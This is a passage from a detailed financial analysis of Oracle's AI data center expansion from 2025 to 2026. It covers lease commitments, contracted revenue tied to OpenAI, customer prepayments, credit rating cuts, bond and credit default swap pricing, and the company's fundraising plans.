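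Oracle had $100 billion of these lease commitments at the end of August 2025, according to *Oracle Lease Commits*, a note by the debt research firm CreditSights. Three months later the total was $248 billion, according to Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025), and Hoffman cited that number in February. Nearly all of it was for data centers and cloud capacity. The leases were to run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle expected them generally to begin by fiscal 2028.

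The total then grew more slowly, reaching $260 billion by the end of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt*, and $288 billion three months later, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

That growth understates how much Oracle signed, because a lease leaves the total once it begins. Between November 2025 and August 2026, Oracle's long-term liability for operating leases that had begun rose from $16.3 billion to $30.6 billion. The total for leases that had not begun still grew by $40 billion, so Oracle must have taken on well over $40 billion of new rent in those nine months.

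Spread evenly over 17 years, $288 billion is about $17 billion a year. Oracle's entire lease cost in fiscal 2026 was $3.4 billion, according to Oracle's *Leases, Other Commitments and Certain Contingencies* (2026). The new rent alone would take more than half of the $32.0 billion that Oracle's operations brought in that year, so its business has to grow a great deal just to keep up with the rent.

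### Whether to treat the rent as debt

Hoffman called the leases debt in substance because missing the payments would be "very, very bad". Better reasons to call them debt are that the rent lasts well over a decade and that Oracle can't cut it in a bad year the way it could cut a dividend. Oracle warns in its annual report that if it overestimates demand or a key customer can't pay, it could be locked into years of commitments for data center space it doesn't need.

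Developers also borrow to build these sites, relying on Oracle's promise to rent them. If Oracle built the sites itself, it would probably have to borrow the money, and the loans would appear on its balance sheet. Moody's argued in February that commitments this large severely limit a company's flexibility, especially if conditions in the AI industry change quickly (Fortune, 2026).

But adding the $288 billion of rent to Oracle's borrowings would exaggerate what it owes. Its borrowings, $125.3 billion in August 2026, exclude future interest. On each $1 billion of its forty-year bonds, for example, Oracle will pay $2.74 billion in interest and then repay the $1 billion, but its balance sheet shows only the $1 billion as debt. The rent, however, includes a cost similar to interest, because landlords charge enough to cover their own financing. On the assumptions in the example lease, $288 billion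 of rent is worth about $177 billion when the leases begin.

The rent is also conditional. Bondholders have already lent Oracle their money, but many of its landlords haven't finished their buildings, and Oracle has said it pays no rent until they do. The rent pays for space and power that Oracle can sell to customers. If sites with enough electricity remain scarce, a long lease at today's rent could turn out to be a bargain.

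These are good reasons to use a smaller number, but not to ignore the rent. The delivery condition protects Oracle if a developer fails to finish, but it doesn't protect Oracle if a customer fails to pay. With the leases counted at $177 billion, Oracle's debt and debt-like obligations total about $303 billion, nearly two and a half times its reported borrowings. This total excludes leases that have already begun.

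### The same commitments at other companies

According to Moody's, Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had $662 billion in leases that had not yet started as of February. If that total includes Oracle's $248 billion, Oracle accounted for more than a third of it despite being the smallest of the five, and the other four had about $414 billion between them. That was roughly nine months of the four companies' combined operating cash flow, based on their last full years, while Oracle's $248 billion was about eleven years of its own operating cash flow at the time.

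Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, thought off-balance-sheet arrangements looked modest beside the enormous cash flows of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, according to City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. His argument holds for those four on Moody's figures, but not for Oracle.

A July study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei used a broader measure and reached a much larger total. *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026) reported that the same five companies had an estimated $1.65 trillion of obligations outside their balance sheets, eight times as much as four years earlier, and about $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. Nikkei worked from the companies' latest financial statements and other materials, and some of its data were estimates. It counted data center leases that had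 not begun and long-term contracts for chips and servers that suppliers had not yet delivered.

Nikkei puts Oracle's part of the total at $273.3 billion at the end of May. That is the sum of Oracle's $260 billion of leases that had not yet started and the $13.3 billion of purchase commitments listed in its annual accounts.

Only $1.8 billion of those purchase commitments fell due in fiscal 2027, but Oracle's capex in the first quarter of that year alone was $28.5 billion, so the $13.3 billion can't include most of the chips Oracle was about to buy. Oracle said in its November 2025 accounts that it excluded some routine purchases and agreements lasting less than a year. Nikkei's figure for Oracle is best read as long-term rent plus a small amount of purchase commitments, and it is a poor guide to how much Oracle will spend on chips.

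Oracle's $273.3 billion in obligations consists of leases and purchase contracts that it discloses in its own name. They therefore don't fit The Next Web's comparison with the off-balance-sheet companies that Enron, an American energy firm, used to hide debt before it collapsed in 2001. Gil Luria, an analyst whom The Next Web quoted, said Enron's crime was hiding those companies, not having them. Oracle's accounts give the total but leave out important details, such as which customer each building is for.

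Oracle's part of Nikkei's estimate was $273.3 billion, or about eight and a half years of its operating cash flow. Meta's part was larger, about $420 billion, but equaled only about three and a half years of its operating cash flow. Meta looks worse when each part is compared with recorded debt, at nearly three times its debt versus about twice for Oracle, but that ratio is misleading because having little debt to begin with raises it.

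More recent figures are less one-sided. Alphabet's and Meta's spending commitments in September each equaled about six years of operating cash flow. Oracle's $288 billion of leases also equaled about six years, based on its cash flow for the year to August. The comparison is rough because the other two companies' totals cover more kinds of spending. Oracle's cash flow that year included large advance payments from customers. Without them, its leases alone equaled more than nine years of cash flow.

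### What customers have promised

Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are contracted revenue that a company hasn't yet recognized. Oracle's RPO grew from $523 billion in November 2025 to $553 billion in February 2026 and continued to rise faster than its unstarted leases.

| Date | Leases not yet in effect | RPO | Share of RPO expected as revenue within 12 months | Share expected within 36 months |
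|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | $100 billion | $455 billion | — | — |
| 30 November 2025 | $248 billion | $523 billion | 10% | 40% |
| 31 May 2026 | $260 billion | $638 billion | 12% | 46% |
| 31 August 2026 | $288 billion | $664 billion | 13% | — |

The order of events supports Oracle's claim that it builds for customers who have already signed. Its RPO more than tripled between June and August 2025, from about $138 billion to $455 billion, and the big jump in leases came the following quarter. A company building on speculation would have signed the leases before it found customers.

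Oracle also expects to recognize the revenue sooner. In November 2025, it expected to recognize about $209 billion within three years. By May 2026, that had risen to about $293 billion, according to Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026). It expected to recognize another 34% of its RPO in the fourth and fifth years and the remaining 20% after that.

RPO is an imperfect measure of the cash still to come because it includes money that customers have already paid for services Oracle hasn't yet delivered. It also doesn't subtract costs. Oracle has to pay for chips, power and staff out of the same $664 billion, so having signed revenue of more than twice the promised rent doesn't show that Oracle can cover the rent.

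The biggest uncertainty is how much of the revenue depends on OpenAI. Hoffman's estimate of more than half came from The Wall Street Journal. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, who writes a newsletter on company accounts, found no figure for any named customer in Oracle's filings or in public statements by Oracle and OpenAI. The widely repeated estimate that OpenAI owes about $300 billion comes from press reports.

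If that estimate is right and hasn't changed, OpenAI's share of Oracle's RPO fell from 57% in November 2025 to 45% in August 2026. The share could be higher, because OpenAI may have signed some of the newer contracts. Even at 45%, one private company would account for nearly half of the revenue that is supposed to justify Oracle's construction.

Oracle's past sales don't show this. No customer accounted for 10% or more of its revenue in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026, as capefearadvisors noted. But in June 2025, Oracle disclosed that it expected a single contract with an unnamed customer to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. That is nearly half of Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2026. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when it depended on large customers for past revenue, but they let it report future revenue as one total.

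Microsoft disclosed in early 2026 that 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog depended on OpenAI, as Roytburg reported. That share is about $280 billion, close to the estimate for Oracle. But Microsoft could absorb the loss of that business much more easily because its operating cash flow in fiscal 2025 was more than four times Oracle's in fiscal 2026.

### When a lease outlasts the customer

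Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, but the company expected to recognize 80% of its May RPO within five years. The contract it presented to analysts as an example of its largest AI deals lasts six years. Oracle acknowledges in its annual report that the length and pricing of its leases typically don't match those of its customer contracts.

If every lease lasts 17 years and every building has one customer on a six-year contract, about $102 billion of the $288 billion in rent falls due while those customers are paying. Oracle has to persuade those customers to renew or find new ones to cover the other $186 billion, nearly two-thirds of the rent it has already promised.

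Whether a site makes money can depend on those later years. In Oracle's example contract, six years of service leave $21 billion of profit before overheads, interest and tax, and the building and its power cost about $2.2 billion a year. If the customer leaves after six years and nobody replaces it, that cost over the remaining 11 years of a 17-year lease comes to about $24 billion, more than the profit. Oracle would spend much less on electricity for an empty building, so the actual cost would be lower, but it could still use up most of the profit.

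Oracle may also need new money to find a second customer. By then the original chips will be at least six years old, and Oracle will have to replace them if the customer wants current ones. A long lease covers only the space for the chips, and the equipment in the example cost about $25 billion.

The risk looks small while computing power is scarce and Oracle can renew or resell expiring capacity at higher prices. If the shortage lasts into the 2030s, customers may compete for Oracle's buildings, and the long leases will help it. But Oracle would have the most trouble filling its buildings if the shortage ended. It warns that it may then be unable to re-let or reassign the space on acceptable terms, or at all.

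Meta can leave its Louisiana data center more easily than Oracle can leave its sites, because Meta's first lease lasts only four years and its guarantee to investors is capped. Meta can also reuse a site for its own products, while Oracle would have to find another company to use it.

A customer that fails partway through its contract would do more damage, because Oracle would lose revenue it was counting on to pay for both the chips and the building. Oracle says in its annual report that some of its customers may be "highly leveraged", meaning they have a lot of debt. If a landlord finishes a building on time but the chips arrive late, Oracle also has to pay rent on a building that brings in nothing, and in some cases it may owe penalties.

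Oracle's older business would offer limited protection. Customers paid it $19.8 billion for software support in fiscal 2026, an amount that has barely changed in three years. The new leases would cost about $17 billion a year, and interest was about $5.7 billion a year in the summer of 2026. Together they would exceed the support revenue, even before the cost of providing the support.

### Customers who pay for the chips

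Oracle has reduced the amount it must raise by getting customers to pay for equipment. Some customers prepay so that Oracle can buy the chips, while others buy the chips themselves and put them in a data center that Oracle runs. Large AI contracts of these two kinds accounted for most of the growth in Oracle's RPO between December 2025 and May 2026. By June, customers had agreed to prepay for or supply $75 billion of equipment, which Oracle said "substantially reduces" the capital it must raise.

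Oracle received $4.6 billion of these prepayments in fiscal 2026, the first it had reported, and $11.4 billion in the following quarter. The $16.0 billion total is about a fifth of the $75 billion. Oracle hasn't said how it expects the rest to divide between cash and chips.

A prepayment moves cash from later years into the present. If a customer signs a $60 billion contract for six years of service and pays $12 billion of it in advance, Oracle's operating cash flow rises by $12 billion when the money arrives. Oracle then recognizes $10 billion of revenue in each year of the contract but collects only $8 billion. Its cash flow looks unusually strong at first, then weaker for the next six years unless other customers make new prepayments.

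Accountants treat part of this arrangement as a loan from the customer. When a customer pays more than a year ahead and the delay significantly affects the deal's value, Oracle records interest expense on the advance at a rate close to what it would pay to borrow. Oracle then delivers services worth more than the advance, rather than paying the interest in cash, and records the extra amount as revenue. At 6%, a year's interest on $16.0 billion would be nearly $1 billion.

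Oracle's cash coverage in June to August 2026 was 81% in its published accounts, and the prepayments make a large difference to that figure. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Treatment of the $11.4 billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Cash coverage | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as operating cash, as Oracle's accounts do | 23.1 | 28.5 | 81% | 5.4 |
| Leave it out | 11.7 | 28.5 | 41% | 16.8 |
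| Leave it out and deduct it from capex | 11.7 | 17.1 | 69% | 5.4 |

The last row shows the case where the same customers bought the same chips themselves. Oracle would have needed as much outside money as it did with the prepayments, but its coverage would have been 69% instead of 81%. Coverage can therefore change with the wording of a contract even when the cash Oracle needs stays the same.

Leaving out the prepayments also lowers Oracle's coverage over a full year. It falls from 62% to 41% in the year to August 2026, and from 57% to 49% in fiscal 2026, when the prepayments were smaller.

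There is a good case for counting customers' prepayments. Without the $11.4 billion it received, Oracle would have needed to borrow more, sell more shares or buy fewer chips. A prepayment has no repayment date and doesn't dilute shareholders. It also protects Oracle if the customer fails, because Oracle has less of its own money tied up in the equipment. A customer that has already paid for chips also has a strong reason to stay and use them.

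Oracle publishes a figure that reflects this reading. Its "net cash outlay for capital expenditures" subtracts prepayments from capex and adjusts for short-term financing from its manufacturers. For the quarter, it was $18.0 billion, more than a third lower than ordinary capex. Oracle introduced the measure in June, in the same results that showed its cash deficit for fiscal 2026.

But the money is an advance. Oracle must still build the data center and run it for years, and the revenue it recognizes against the advance will bring in no new cash. If it fails to deliver, the customer will presumably want its money back or some other compensation. It is also hard for Oracle to keep collecting advances at the same pace. Oracle expected $20 to $25 billion of prepayments in fiscal 2027, as capefearadvisors noted, and collected about half of that in the first three months, which leaves roughly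 $3 to $4.5 billion a quarter for the rest of the year.

The $5.4 billion shortfall is the right measure of how much money Oracle needed from investors in those three months. The 41% figure is the better measure for Hoffman's question, whether Oracle's business produces enough cash to pay for what it builds. By that measure, Oracle's coverage was lower in the summer of 2026 than in the year before it, even though the published figure had risen from 57% to 81%.

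When customers pay for the chips, Oracle can take on a contract without raising money to buy them, but it may still commit to many years of rent. In September, Oracle said it had signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts that would not add to its plans to raise capital. Over the same quarter, its commitments for leases that had not yet started grew by $28 billion. Some of those leases may serve older contracts, but the chips need a building and power no matter who pays for them.

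Oracle's move in November to raise $20 billion is consistent with what it said about the new contracts. In June, it forecast raising about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, and the common stock it sold over the summer raised only half of that. The prepayments kept that need from growing but didn't eliminate it.

### Whether AI has paying customers

If Hoffman was right that AI is funded by investors and "not paying customers", much of Oracle's contracted future revenue (RPO) depends on OpenAI's ability to raise more money.

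OpenAI was the best example for her argument. In February, its spending commitments totaled about $1.4 trillion, roughly 70 times its annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year). Roytburg reported that OpenAI planned to cover the gap by raising ever-larger rounds from a shrinking group of investors.

Revenue then grew very quickly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected the two to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. Companies and individuals were paying for AI on a large scale. Hoffman's statement was already too strong in February, and by July it was wrong about the industry.

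Her statement also described Oracle's customers too broadly. Meta, one of the companies Oracle said it was building for, pays its bills mostly from advertising. By August 2026, Oracle's customers had paid $16.0 billion in advance for services. Oracle hasn't named those customers, so some of that money may have originally come from investors.

The more important question for Oracle is whether OpenAI will earn enough to pay what it has promised. In May 2026, Oracle expected to recognize about $217 billion of its RPO in the two years from June 2027 and the same amount in the next two years, an average of about $108 billion a year. If OpenAI owes $300 billion of the total RPO on the same schedule as other customers, it will owe Oracle about $50 billion a year.

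That is half of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in July 2026. OpenAI would also have to pay its staff and its other suppliers, including Microsoft, which expects a similar total. It could cover all of this from revenue if its sales keep growing at close to their recent pace through 2027. If growth slows sharply, OpenAI will need investors to cover part of Oracle's bill.

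## What lenders, rating agencies and shareholders concluded

Investors kept funding Oracle through 2026, but charged it far more by the end of the year. To borrow for five years, Oracle paid 1.15 percentage points more than the US government in February and 2.75 points more in November. Between the two debt sales, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment-grade level, and the shares lost about a quarter of their value.

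### A lawsuit and a record order book

Lenders showed signs of unease before the February raise. In December 2025, Blue Owl Capital decided not to fund a $10 billion Oracle data center. According to Ranganathan's August 2026 Reuters analysis, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, the Financial Times attributed the decision to worries about Oracle's debt and spending commitments, but Blue Owl said Oracle's debt had nothing to do with it.

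In January 2026, some of Oracle's bondholders sued it. Hoffman reported that they accused Oracle of misleading them about its plans to raise more money, which they said had triggered a "swift and bracing" selloff. She gave only the bondholders' side, but their accusation fits with the complaint in IFR that Oracle had been noncommittal about how it would pay for its data centers.

Later borrowing can hurt existing bondholders, because new lenders usually have an equal claim on a company's assets if it fails. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and its assets would fetch $60 billion in a bankruptcy, so lenders would get back 60 cents on the dollar. If it borrows another $50 billion and buys equipment that would fetch only $15 billion, lenders would get back 50 cents. The market value of the existing bonds falls as soon as investors expect the new borrowing.

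A few weeks after the suit, investors placed $129 billion of orders for $25 billion of new Oracle bonds. This time, Oracle had told them how much it planned to borrow in 2026. The spread, or extra yield over US government debt of similar length, was moderate, ranging from 0.95 percentage points on the three-year bonds to 1.70 points on the twenty-year bonds, which paid 6.55% a year.

Bank of America's analysts saw the sale as also good news for other borrowers. Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported that Meta's bonds gained slightly afterward, with their spread narrowing by about 0.03 percentage points. The move was tiny, but a sale this large might have been expected to widen other technology companies' spreads.

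### Why lenders bought the bonds and also paid for insurance

Hoffman noted that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had "skyrocketed" by the time investors rushed to buy the bonds.

Lenders can think a bond is risky and still want it at the right price. An investor who expects to lose an average of 0.5% a year to defaults will buy a bond that yields 1.45 percentage points more than government debt. The order book shows that investors liked the bonds at February's yields, but it is weak evidence of how safe they thought Oracle was.

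The orders also overstated demand, since the average buyer in February received about 19 cents of bonds for each dollar ordered. A fund that wanted $100 million and expected that allotment had to order more than $500 million. If every fund did the same, the $129 billion in orders would represent about $25 billion of real demand. Real demand was probably somewhere between those two figures.

Many people buy insurance on Oracle's debt because they have lent the company money. The insurance is a credit default swap, in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if Oracle defaults. At a price of 2.95%, insuring $10 million of debt costs $295,000 a year. A bank that has lent heavily to Oracle's data center developers can buy swaps to reduce its risk without selling the loans. More lending therefore increases demand for swaps and raises their price. Investors who buy Oracle's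 swaps to bet against AI in general raise it further.

The price kept rising after February. It reached 2.15% in the summer, the highest in 18 years, according to Ranganathan. On 19 October, CNBC reported a quote of 2.95%, according to EconoTimes. A quote is one dealer's price at one moment, so it is weaker evidence than an average of many trades.

If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, as traders often assume, an insurance price of 2.95% a year implies a default risk of about 5% a year, or 22% over five years. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit on top of their expected losses and because hedging inflates the price. But neither reason easily explains why the price rose so much in 2026, unless hedging also grew quickly. Bond investors were also demanding much more from Oracle by then.

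### S&P's cut to BBB-

On 9 July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. A year earlier, it had warned of a possible cut by giving the rating a negative outlook. The new rating had a stable outlook, which means S&P didn't expect to change it soon.

The main reason was that Oracle planned to spend much more than S&P had expected. S&P had forecast $60 billion of capex for fiscal 2027, while Oracle forecast $90 to $95 billion. S&P therefore raised its forecast of that year's cash deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion. S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments", according to PPC Land, a news site that covers digital advertising.

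S&P also thought Oracle was becoming a riskier kind of company. Cloud infrastructure brought in 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expected almost 60% by fiscal 2028. Its customers are less loyal than those who buy database software, and it needs far more money up front. S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" and estimated that it accounted for about half of Oracle's signed revenue, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be left with spare capacity, and it has much less use for that than Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could use it for their own products.

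This is close to Hoffman's argument, and it comes from analysts with no stake in Oracle's share price. But S&P differed from her on the outcome. It expected the deficit to peak in fiscal 2027 and free cash flow to be positive by fiscal 2029. It also expected Oracle to sell more shares if its rating came under pressure.

S&P's rating depends on that forecast coming true. On a call on 13 July, its analysts said that Oracle's finances weren't investment grade at the time but that S&P was "giving the company time to prove their business case". Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, quoted the analysts in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) and argued that Oracle didn't deserve the benefit of the doubt.

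His best evidence is S&P's own description of its uncertainty. S&P called Oracle a "show me" story and described itself as always "playing catch up" with the company's spending forecasts. His objection about interest costs is weaker. S&P expected Oracle's debt to grow 412% from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs to grow only 271%, and he concluded that Oracle's interest rates would have to fall. That doesn't follow if the debt figure includes leases, because companies don't report most of their rent as interest.

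S&P said it could cut Oracle's rating again if the company's debt stayed above 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Andrew Chang, an S&P analyst, told Reuters he expected the ratio to peak at 4.4, which leaves little room for error. If EBITDA came in just over 2% below forecast, with debt unchanged, the ratio would reach 4.5.

The ratio also leaves out much of what Oracle has promised to pay. S&P can't have included all $260 billion of the leases that hadn't begun, although PPC Land reported that it adds them to Oracle's debt. Including them all would have taken the ratio well above ten. Chang put it at 3.6 in May, while Oracle's reported debt alone was about 4.3 times EBITDA by Reuters' calculation. S&P may count each lease only when it begins, in which case the leases will put upward pressure on the ratio as buildings open.

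### Moody's and Fitch

In November 2026, Moody's and Fitch rated Oracle one step higher than S&P did. But Moody's had given Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025 because it expected high debt and increasingly negative free cash flow, according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). In February 2026, Moody's said no other company building AI data centers on this scale was "as leveraged or cash flow negative" as Oracle.

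Moody's kept Oracle's Baa2 rating and negative outlook on 2 November, when the company launched its second raise of the year. Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported that Moody's thought Oracle's AI projects could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased buildings. Moody's put free cash flow for the year to August at minus $35 billion. The usual definition gives about minus $29 billion, mostly because it doesn't subtract dividends.

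Fitch was the most confident of the three. In February, it said it might act if Oracle's debt stayed above 3.5 times EBITDA, or above 4 times with rent included. In November, it affirmed the BBB rating with a stable outlook and said it didn't expect Oracle to raise "material incremental capital" after the new sale (Ehsan, 2026, *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*). The rating is therefore vulnerable if Oracle needs more money.

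Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley said in the summer that a second agency might move Oracle to the lowest investment-grade level by the end of the year. Neither Moody's nor Fitch had done so when Oracle sold its November bonds. Tyler considered a downgrade to junk a medium-term risk that depended on how well Oracle delivered its data centers and earned money from them.

### What a junk rating would change

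A junk rating would shrink the pool of investors who can lend to Oracle and force some existing bondholders to sell, including funds that track an investment-grade index and must sell bonds that leave it. In July, Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US corporate bond index, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026). If many funds had to sell at once, they would struggle to find enough buyers without a large drop in price.

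S&P couldn't trigger this alone, because Bloomberg's index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Moody's or Fitch would also have to cut Oracle by two steps. Some funds have stricter rules and might sell sooner.

A downgrade would mostly leave the interest on Oracle's existing fixed-rate bonds unchanged, but it would make other financing more expensive. The rating-linked interest on Oracle's $10 billion credit line could rise by up to $62.5 million a year if it used the whole line. Ranganathan reported that $14 billion of debt for a data center in Michigan is also tied to Oracle's rating. The larger cost would come from issuing new bonds and refinancing old ones. One extra percentage point on all of Oracle's $125.3 billion of borrowings would eventually add about $1.25 billion a year, though the longest-dated bonds won't mature for decades.

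A lower rating can affect construction too. Oracle has warned that a downgrade could worsen the terms of its data center leases. Weeks before S&P's decision, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). A company may therefore have to meet credit requirements to get electricity for a new site, as well as to borrow.

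Oracle already bears some of the higher borrowing cost that comes with a junk rating. Its bonds yielded 7% to 8% in August, which Ranganathan described as normal for junk. If Oracle were downgraded to junk, its yields might rise less than the change in rating would suggest, unless forced selling pushed them much higher.

### The price of borrowing in November

The November sale shows most clearly how lenders' views changed, because Oracle sold bonds of similar lengths in February and November. Ehsan listed the spreads and the new interest rates. In the fourth row, the February bond matures in 2036 and the November bond in 2037.

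| Bond matures in | February spread | November spread | November interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.95 points | 2.40 points | 7.00% |
| 2031 | 1.15 points | 2.75 points | 7.45% |
| 2033 | 1.30 points | 3.05 points | 7.85% |
| 2036 or 2037 | 1.45 points | 3.10 points | 8.00% |
| 2046 | 1.70 points | 3.35 points | 8.65% |

Part of the increase came from higher US government yields, which affect every borrower. They accounted for about one percentage point of the 2.45-point rise in the rate on Oracle's three-year bonds. On the twenty-year bonds, government yields added about 0.45 points and Oracle's wider spread over them added 1.65.

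Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on the $10 billion it borrowed in November. Wider spreads account for about $162 million of that, which a company with $67 billion of revenue can afford. The higher rates matter more for whether new projects are worthwhile. Oracle's example AI contract would earn roughly 16% a year after tax, about twice the 7.8% average rate on the new bonds. At a 14% margin, it would earn about 7%, which is less than Oracle pays on the bonds before tax relief.

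The swap market priced Oracle's risk similarly. Five years of insurance was quoted at 2.95%, close to the 2.75-point spread on Oracle's five-year bonds two weeks later. An investor who bought the bonds and insured them at October's price would have earned slightly less than on government debt. Because the two prices were so close, the high cost of insurance can't be dismissed as a quirk of a small market.

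### Oracle beside the other four

Quirke (2026) reported in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* that in July Microsoft had the top rating, AAA, while Alphabet had AA+ and Amazon had AA. Amazon's rating was seven steps above Oracle's, and Microsoft's was nine steps above. Quirke did not include Meta, but Reuters reported that Meta and the other three each had debt of less than one year's EBITDA.

Their ratings were this high even though their cash was running short. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 across the six largest hyperscalers, among which it counted Oracle and SpaceX. Rating agencies tolerate a cash deficit much more readily in a company that starts with little debt and has another business to fall back on. This supports Hoffman's distinction more directly than cash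 coverage does, because Amazon's free cash flow had also turned negative.

Insurance on Oracle's debt cost 2.15% a year in the summer, compared with about 0.8% for its peers. The gap is a reasonable estimate of how much more risk investors saw in Oracle.

Ranganathan's comparison of bond yields shows a much bigger gap but is unreliable. It puts Oracle's yields at 7% to 8% and those of Alphabet and Amazon at 2.5% to 3.5%. The US government was paying about 3.6% to borrow for three years in February, and companies rarely borrow in dollars for less than the government. The lower figures probably include bonds in currencies with lower interest rates, since Alphabet borrows in six currencies. In the spring, Meta's dollar bonds due in 2066 paid only 0.4 percentage points less than Oracle's.

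### The share price, from September 2025 to November 2026

If Oracle's plan succeeds, its shareholders could make several times their money, while its lenders get only their interest. Brad Briner, who oversees North Carolina's public pension investments, told Reuters that bondholders "get the downside risks but don't get as much upside". Oracle's share price therefore doesn't prove whether lenders are worried or satisfied.

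Oracle's shares peaked in September 2025, the month it reported that its signed revenue had more than tripled. Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported that the shares had lost more than half their value by 3 February 2026. Most of the fall came before Oracle announced its financing plan. The shares were at about $160 around the time of the February sale, which puts the peak above $300, and they fell sharply that week after Oracle's post about OpenAI. Other companies' shares were also falling over OpenAI, including Microsoft's, which dropped 12% after it disclosed how much of its future cloud business depended on OpenAI.

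The shares then recovered to nearly $260 in June, a price implied by Ranganathan's early August statement that they had since halved to $129. Oracle's plan to sell $20 billion of stock was public throughout, so it can't by itself explain both the recovery and the fall. Oracle's June results had shown more spending and leases than investors expected. Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) reports that the shares rose 2.7% on the day S&P cut the rating, so the downgrade may have come as little surprise.

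Oracle sold its $20 billion of common stock from June to August, while its share price was falling. Its share count grew by roughly 140 million over the summer. If all of those shares came from the program, Oracle sold them at an average of about $140, well below February's price.

Oracle's shares rose 10.7% to $144.54 on 28 October, after the company promised to cap new fundraising at $20 billion through fiscal 2030, excluding refinancing, and forecast a return to positive free cash flow. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, credited the cap for the rise. But Oracle announced the cap and the forecast together, so we can't tell from the share price which one investors liked.

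The shares lost their gain within two trading days, falling back to $130.67 by 30 October. On 2 November, Oracle launched a sale that used the whole $20 billion at once. Ehsan treated this as a test of the promise, but Oracle had kept to it. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, had said in October that the company needed up to $20 billion for the rest of the fiscal year. The sale was still surprising because it came so soon and at such a low price. Oracle sold the shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

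The shares closed at $119.22 that day, which took about $35 billion off Oracle's market value. Dilution explains only about $1.3 billion of this, the discount buyers got on 86.2 million shares sold at $14.67 below the last price. The rest of the fall fits Myers and Majluf's theory better than anything in February did, because investors saw managers choose to sell at a low price instead of waiting. Investors may also have been reacting to the 8% interest rates or to other news.

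In *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, Moadel (2026) reported that the shares were up about 6% by late morning the next day and linked the rise to relief that Oracle had finished raising money. CoreWeave, which also rents out AI computing power, was up 7% that morning without having sold stock or bonds, so some of Oracle's gain probably had little to do with its own finances.

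## Whether Oracle can reach the point of funding itself

Oracle borrowed at rates of 7% to 8.65% in November 2026. In a statement dated 20 November, it called that month's sale its "final capital raise" and described itself as "fully funded for this investment cycle", which EconoTimes gives as fiscal 2027 to 2030. If Oracle is right, the cash shortfall that worried Hoffman will end in about two years. Its targets are consistent with one another, but the money it has raised probably won't last until then unless suppliers and customers help pay for equipment in fiscal 2028.

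### The plan for fiscal 2027

In June 2026, Oracle forecast gross capex of $90 to $95 billion for the year to May 2027. It expected customers to repay $20 to $25 billion of that, leaving about $70 billion net. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, didn't say when customers would repay the money, according to Outlook Business. Analysts had expected $67.7 billion, close to the net figure but about a quarter below the gross one. Sherwood News thought Oracle had introduced the net measure to "soften the blow" of its true spending.

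The missing timetable is less of a worry than it was, because customers had already prepaid $11.4 billion by the end of August.

Oracle also expected to raise about $40 billion during the fiscal year, half of it through the share program it had announced in February. That left about $30 billion of net capex to cover from its operations and savings. Excluding prepayments, Oracle's operations generated $27.4 billion in cash in fiscal 2026, so the plan nearly balanced even if that figure didn't grow, though Oracle would have had to pay its dividends out of savings.

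The capex forecast looks less secure. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter, a pace that would bring the full year to $114 billion. To stay within the forecast $95 billion, it can spend an average of about $22 billion in each of the other three quarters, 22% less than in the first.

### What Oracle promised in October and what it forecast

At a meeting with investors on 28 October, Oracle set a limit on its fundraising and gave several forecasts, which 财联社 and Ehsan reported:

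- Through fiscal 2030, Oracle would raise at most another $20 billion, with $10 billion from new shares and $10 billion from new debt. The limit excludes the refinancing of existing debt and the share program it had already completed.
- Capex would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029.
- Free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029.
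- Net debt, meaning debt minus cash, would be less than 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2029.

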